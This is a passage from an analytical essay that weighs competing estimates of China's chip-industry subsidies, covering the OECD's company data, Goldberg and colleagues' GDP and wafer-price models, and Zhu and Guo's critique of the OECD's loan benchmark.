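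The 10% and 2% figures also aren't directly comparable, because the first covers two high years for China and the second is a longer-run world average that includes the Chinese firms. The OECD publishes only regional averages and keeps company figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two heavily supported chipmakers account for much of the 10%.

Size explains some of the gap. The OECD found that smaller companies across the database tend to receive more support relative to revenue, and none of the four Chinese firms in the 2019 study was among the world's 20 largest chip companies. But size can't explain all of it, because that study also included Vanguard, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker that is smaller than SMIC but wasn't among the five firms with the most support for their size.

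Rapid building can also raise support relative to sales, because a company may receive grants years before its new factories produce any revenue. For the typical manufacturer in the 2025 paper, subsidies equalled 0.7% of revenue but nearly 9% of investment in buildings and equipment. Sauvage and Steidl found that the four Chinese chip firms had expanded their assets while earning comparatively low profit margins. Dividing by investment instead of revenue would probably narrow China's lead, though it is unknown by how much.

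The ratio of support to sales can also fall while support rises. Chip companies worldwide received more subsidies in 2024 than in 2023, but their sales grew by 30%, so subsidies fell slightly relative to sales.

Chinese support is getting harder to measure. According to the OECD, many Chinese companies that used to list their grants individually now report a single sum under "other income". China's foreign ministry rejects the OECD's definition of subsidies, according to Li's *China rejects OECD report on industrial subsidies as 'one-sided'*.

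### Which government paid

MAGIC groups companies by where they are headquartered, or by their main place of business if they make little or nothing in their home country. All of a company's support is counted there, whichever government paid it. If an American chipmaker receives $300 million from the United States and $200 million from China, all $500 million appears under North America.

American chip firms have received support in China and Southeast Asia, and European, Japanese and Korean firms have received it in China and the United States. Goldberg and colleagues note that the main sources of Intel's grants and tax breaks in the 2019 study included the United States and China. The OECD couldn't identify which governments had supported Samsung.

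Chinese companies produce mainly at home and get almost all their subsidies from Chinese authorities, so their 10% figure is a fair guide to how heavily China supports its own large chipmakers, apart from equity. But the figure for American companies is a poor guide to what the US government spends, because it includes subsidies from China and leaves out American grants to foreign chipmakers. MAGIC therefore can't show whether China outspent the United States.

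### Subsidies and market share

The OECD also estimates that subsidies explain about 22% of the gains in global market share among all companies that grew between 2005 and 2023, and almost 60% of the gains among Chinese ones. If a typical Chinese manufacturer's share of its world market rose from 2% to 7%, subsidies would account for almost three of those five percentage points.

Cause and effect are hard to separate because officials may favour companies that are already growing, and companies with strong prospects may find it easier to get state loans. The estimate also covers every industry in the database, from cement to solar panels, so the share for chips could be well above or below 60%.

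## The case that China's support is not unusual for its size

Goldberg and colleagues, who dispute the OECD's test of state equity, find that China subsidises its chip industry heavily but "is not an outlier when accounting for the size of its market". They use two separate methods. The first adds up government programmes and compares the totals with GDP, and the second works backwards from the prices that chip factories charge.

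### Adding up the policies

The first estimate starts from Global Trade Alert, a public inventory of government measures that affect foreign businesses. Goldberg and colleagues used software to pick out industrial policies announced in 2010–2022, searched them for chip-related terms, and had research assistants check each matching policy and find its budget. They identified 58 policies in 17 countries.

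The values are announced totals that count loans and share purchases in full. Goldberg and colleagues defend this by arguing that the government can't spend the same dollar on both chips and something else. That is reasonable for measuring a government's priorities.

They then divide each country's total for the 13 years by its average yearly GDP. The result is $51 per $1,000 of GDP for South Korea and $42 for China, which averages about 0.4% of GDP a year for South Korea and 0.3% for China.

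China's GDP averaged 12 trillion dollars, so a ratio of 42 dollars per 1,000 dollars of GDP implies a total of about 500 billion dollars. Because these numbers are rounded, the total behind the ratio could be anywhere from 480 to 530 billion. Even the low end is more than three times the 142 billion in Kennedy's chart.

China's support looks ordinary when compared only with South Korea's. The table adds three countries, using approximate average GDP and the major policies that Goldberg and colleagues list for each.

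| Country | Chip policies, 2010–2022 | Average yearly GDP | Per 1,000 dollars of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 77 billion dollars | 1.5 trillion dollars | 51 |
| China | 500 billion | 12 trillion | 42 |
| India | 19 billion | 2.4 trillion | 8 |
| Japan | 15 billion | 5.2 trillion | 3 |
| United States | 39 billion | 19 trillion | 2 |

On these figures, China spent about 20 times as much as the United States relative to the size of its economy. The American row leaves out the investment tax credit, but adding even the high estimate of 113 billion dollars would raise that row's figure only to 8. If the 500 billion figure is right, it would be more natural to say there are two outliers.

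### Two fragile inputs

More than nine-tenths of China's total comes from one source, a Chinese market research firm called JW Insights. Chinese ministries usually announce chip policies without budgets and leave the provinces to design and pay for them, so Goldberg and colleagues could put a value on only one national policy, the Big Fund. For the provinces, they used JW Insights' figures for 2016–2022, which the Financial Times reported in November 2023. They don't know how the firm made its estimates or whether these include the Big Fund's own investments, and they warn that the Chinese numbers are uncertain. They removed display panels from the 2021 and 2022 figures but had no breakdown for earlier years, which may still include them.

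Subtracting the Big Fund from JW Insights' 500 billion dollars leaves roughly 450 billion for the provinces, or about 65 billion a year. That is about four times what SIA had expected the whole Chinese chip industry to invest in 2022 (15.3 billion), and provincial governments can't plausibly have spent that much every year on chips alone. JW Insights may have counted all investment in each province, including companies' own money, in which case much of the 500 billion isn't government support.

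The Big Fund entry also looks wrong, mostly in its timing. Goldberg and colleagues enter 47 billion dollars for 2014, when phase one had raised only about 20 billion. Phases one and two together come to about 47 billion, but phase two dates from 2019, so the total probably belongs in the period but not in 2014. Replacing 47 billion with 20 billion would only lower China's ratio from 42 to 40.

South Korea's figure depends just as heavily on one item, the Korean New Deal of 2021, which accounts for 72 of its 77 billion dollars. The New Deal was a broad pandemic recovery programme that funded green energy and social protection as well as technology, and Goldberg and colleagues don't explain how they estimated the part that went to chips. If even a fifth of the 72 billion went to something other than chips, South Korea's total would fall below China's.

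Without the JW Insights figures, China's ratio drops from 42 to 4. Replacing them with the 50 billion dollars that Varadarajan and colleagues count for local funds gives 8, the same as India's ratio. So China's support may well be unexceptional relative to GDP, but the best reason to think so is that the 500 billion dollar figure is far too high. South Korea's ratio would be 3 without the New Deal.

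Some of the errors are in the opposite direction. The provincial figures start only in 2016, and Global Trade Alert records new announcements, so it misses tax breaks and budgets already in place. Goldberg and colleagues found no chip policy in Taiwan, although the OECD identified Taiwan as a major supporter of its chip firms. In a talk summarised by Princeton University (2025), Goldberg said that if the effects of support build up over time, the accumulated total may matter more than the yearly amount.

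That point favours China in one respect, because its rivals did much of their spending before 2010. The American military bought 72% of all integrated circuits produced in 1965. Taiwan's government ran a public pilot plant, carried the risk of the early research, and then spun off TSMC, now the world's largest contract chipmaker. In South Korea the state paid for most chip research through the 1980s. Goldberg and colleagues know of no follower country that built a successful chip industry without aggressive state help early on. This is good evidence that China's approach is normal for a country trying to catch up, but not that the amount is normal, since nobody has measured these older programmes on the same scale.

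### Working back from wafer prices

The second estimate uses prices rather than government budgets. If a government pays part of the cost of making chips, factories in that country should have unusually low costs. Researchers can't see those costs, so they look at prices.

Goldberg and colleagues used a confidential industry survey in which chip design firms report what they paid contract factories for wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. The survey has 17,089 responses from 2004–2019. Each gives the price, quantity, technology and country of the factory, but not the factory's name.

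To infer costs from prices, they first estimated how readily buyers switch suppliers. When one country's factories raise their price for a given technology by 1%, their orders for it fall by about 16%. Factories facing such price-sensitive buyers can't charge much above cost, so most of the price must be cost. The calculation also allows for factories that accept lower profits now because the experience of making more chips lowers their later costs.

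They then explained the cost of each wafer as follows:

log cost = country effect + technology effect + quarter effect + *a* × log quality + *b* × log wage + *c* × log experience + error

The technology effect removes the extra cost of more advanced chips. The quarter effect removes changes in the price of materials and equipment, which factories everywhere buy on world markets. Quality depends on features such as the number of circuit layers, and wages are average manufacturing wages in each country. The country effect is the persistent difference in a country's wafer prices that remains after these adjustments, and Goldberg and colleagues interpret it as the average production subsidy.

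A factory learns most from its own past output of a technology, and less from its output of other technologies and from other countries' output of the same one. In these estimates, 14% of foreign experience carries over, so if Taiwan has made a million wafers of a certain type and China has made none, China starts with the equivalent of about 140,000 wafers of experience. Doubling total experience cuts costs by about 22%.

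The table gives the resulting costs relative to Taiwan, along with approximate results from the August 2024 version of the study, which used data up to 2015 and an earlier form of the model.

| Country | February 2026 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6.81% lower | 28% lower |
| South Korea | 6.62% lower | 12% lower |
| China | 6.28% lower | 2% lower |
| Singapore | 6.15% lower | 16% lower |
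| Europe | 4.91% lower | 1% higher |
| United States | 4.27% lower | 14% higher |

Goldberg and colleagues' model estimates that a wafer costing 1,000 dollars to make in Taiwan would cost about 937 dollars in China and 932 in Japan. China isn't an outlier in either the 2024 or the 2026 version of the model, which is some evidence that its support is not unusual. But the American estimate moved by 18 percentage points between versions, so the half-point gap between China and Japan means very little. Goldberg and colleagues called the model a "proof of concept" in 2024, and in 2026 they still say it is "not yet a definitive tool".

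### What the cost gap can and cannot contain

A country effect is what the equation's other variables leave unexplained, so it includes the effect of anything the equation omits. Cheap electricity, older equipment that a factory has already paid off, or engineers who earn less than average wages suggest would each lower it. Some of these may come from government help and some may not.

The model's treatment of profit is a bigger worry. Under the 2026 estimates, even a factory with no competitors would make a profit of at most about 14% of the price after paying to make the wafer. Yet according to Goldberg and colleagues, TSMC's operating margin, which is calculated after overheads, averaged 38.9% in the years that the 2024 version covered. If the model treats some of TSMC's profit as cost, it overstates Taiwan's costs and makes every other country look subsidised by comparison. That could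 explain why even the United States appears to have subsidised production. It would affect the comparison between China and Japan much less.

Some of what the model counts as learning could also be the effect of subsidies. China entered the market for 90-nanometre chips, a fairly advanced type in the mid-2000s, at a much lower price than Taiwan and Japan, and its price then fell only slowly. In 2024 Goldberg and colleagues wrote that China's flat prices would be consistent with the government subsidising early production until experience brought costs down. In 2026 they attributed the low entry price partly to learning from abroad. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out early subsidies, but pointed out that other latecomers also entered below the leaders' prices. This is a fair reply, but latecomers are also the countries most likely to subsidise entry.

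Even a perfect version of this model would miss most of the Chinese support that other estimates count, because it measures only support that lowers the cost of each additional wafer. That cost stays roughly the same when a state fund pays for the building and machines, or when a firm receives a research grant. State share purchases, the largest channel in Ebrahimi's count of support for equipment firms, would therefore hardly appear. The survey data also exclude memory chips, which China has backed heavily through firms such as YMTC.

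The period is also a problem, because the model gives a single average for 2004–2019 and most of those years came before the Big Fund. If China's production subsidies had started only in 2015, an average of 6.28% over 16 years would mean about 20% in each of the last five. The data also stop in 2019. The model is best read as evidence that Chinese contract chipmakers didn't have an extraordinary advantage in running costs before the pandemic.

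### The China Finance 40 Forum's reply to the OECD

Zhu and Guo (2026) defend China's record in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, using company accounts, the same kind of evidence the OECD uses. Their data come from the annual reports of more than 5,300 non-financial companies listed in mainland China. Both economists work in Beijing at the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank whose core members include government experts, and Guo used to work at China's central bank.

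They argue that subsidies can explain the rise of China's new industries only if those industries get a disproportionate share and the subsidies are large enough to matter. By their count, neither is true. Reported subsidies peaked at 227 billion yuan in 2022 and fell to 176 billion in 2025, or 0.3% of revenue. About two-thirds went to what they call the old economy. Borrowing shows a similar pattern, with construction, utilities and transport taking 51% of new debt in 2018–2025.

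This evidence is useful for Chinese industry as a whole but reveals little about chips. Zhu and Guo look separately at 57 leading firms in emerging industries, but they group chipmakers with makers of electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels. The one chipmaker they discuss is SMIC. Its subsidies fell from nearly 5% of revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025, and from more than 300% of net profit to 22%. SMIC clearly depends less on grants than it did, but 2.3% is still more than seven times the average for listed companies, and it excludes cheap loans and equity.

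Results for broader groups show the same pattern. Zhu and Guo classify firms with high research spending and good profits as new economy and divide them by how much plant and equipment they own. In 2025, subsidies equalled 17.3% of net profit for new-economy firms with heavy assets, the group most like chip factories, and 7.3% for old-economy firms with heavy assets. The old economy receives more money in total largely because it is bigger.

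A change in reporting may also explain part of the decline since 2022. The OECD has found that many Chinese firms now include their grants in "other income".

Zhu and Guo find that new-economy firms raise most of their outside money by selling shares, and treat this as market finance, "fundamentally different" from a subsidy. For chipmakers, this assumes the point in dispute, because state funds often buy the shares. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies such as HiSilicon, so the study can't show whether support has shifted towards firms that publish no accounts.

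Zhu and Guo's best argument concerns loans. The OECD estimates that large Chinese manufacturers received subsidies worth 2.4% of revenue in 2005–2024, with cheap loans accounting for 1.6 percentage points. Without those loans, Zhu and Guo say, Chinese firms would have received no more than manufacturers elsewhere. They object that the OECD treats China's loan prime rate as the lowest rate a safe borrower could get, then adds a margin for risk. In March 2026, 48.8% of Chinese loans were priced below the prime rate and 41.9% above it, so it looks more like a midpoint. Guo repeated the objection in July, according to Caixin Global's *Economist challenges OECD view that subsidies fueled China's emerging industries* (2026).

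The choice of benchmark interest rate can determine whether a loan counts as subsidized. Suppose the prime rate is 3%, a typical borrower's risk adds 1.5 points, and a chipmaker borrows 10 billion yuan at 3%. If the 1.5 points are added to the prime rate, a private lender would charge 4.5%, and the firm receives 150 million yuan of support a year. If the prime rate already includes a typical borrower's risk, the support is zero.

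Zhu and Guo are probably right that the prime rate is too high as a starting point, but that doesn't mean the loans are at market rates. State banks dominate Chinese lending, and if they lend cheaply to nearly everyone, the average rate will be low too. A government bond or interbank rate would be a better starting point. VoxChina's *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick* makes a similar criticism of the prime rate but accepts that some loans below it may involve state support. It adds that outsiders can't reproduce the OECD's headline numbers because the company data and risk margins are not public.

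The OECD doesn't appear to have answered these critics directly, and its published method gives another reason for caution. The OECD can't see the terms of individual loans, so it calculates each firm's interest rate by dividing a year's interest payments by the firm's average debt over that year and the one before. A firm that mostly takes short loans could look subsidised because short loans tend to have lower interest rates, unless the benchmark accounts for loan length.

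Beijing's official response is broader and contains no rival estimate. According to Xinhua's *China says OECD report findings on industrial subsidies one-sided, arbitrary* (2026), the commerce ministry said that the OECD had used loose definitions and a biased sample, and that China's subsidies comply with WTO rules. The ministry also accused the OECD of crediting Chinese firms' gains in market share "solely" to subsidies. That is inaccurate, because the OECD attributes almost 60% of the gains to subsidies, which leaves room for the efficiency and scale that the ministry emphasises. Xinhua's *OECD report utterly wrong on issue of subsidies* (2026), a commentary published the next day, argued that OECD members subsidise too, and put the European Union's subsidies at 1.44 trillion euros for 2021–2030. That figure covers every industry, and by its own account the EU had distributed only a little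 over 300 billion euros of it by 2024.

### Dividing by GDP or by sales

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same total. Goldberg and colleagues divide by GDP, the OECD divides by company sales, and the two can rank the same countries in opposite orders. Here are two invented countries:

| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 12 trillion dollars | 1.5 trillion dollars |
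| Yearly chip support | 12 billion | 3 billion |
| Yearly chip sales | 60 billion | 150 billion |
| Support relative to GDP | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Support relative to sales | 20% | 2% |

The small country gives twice as much support relative to its GDP, but the large country's chipmakers get ten times as much support per dollar of sales. Support relative to GDP measures how much of its resources a state devotes to chips, but competitors care about support relative to sales because it measures the advantage a firm gets.

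A young industry with small sales will score high on the second measure under almost any government policy, and its score can later fall without a change in policy. If the large country's chip sales grew fivefold and its support stayed the same, its score would fall from 20% to 4%. China's sales may also be growing. Caixin Global reported that its exports of integrated circuits rose 96.1% in the first half of 2026.

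However, support as a share of GDP is a poor guide to its effect on other countries. The cost of a chip factory doesn't rise in proportion to a country's GDP. If China and South Korea spent the same share of GDP on chips, China could pay for roughly eight times as many factories, all selling into the same world market.
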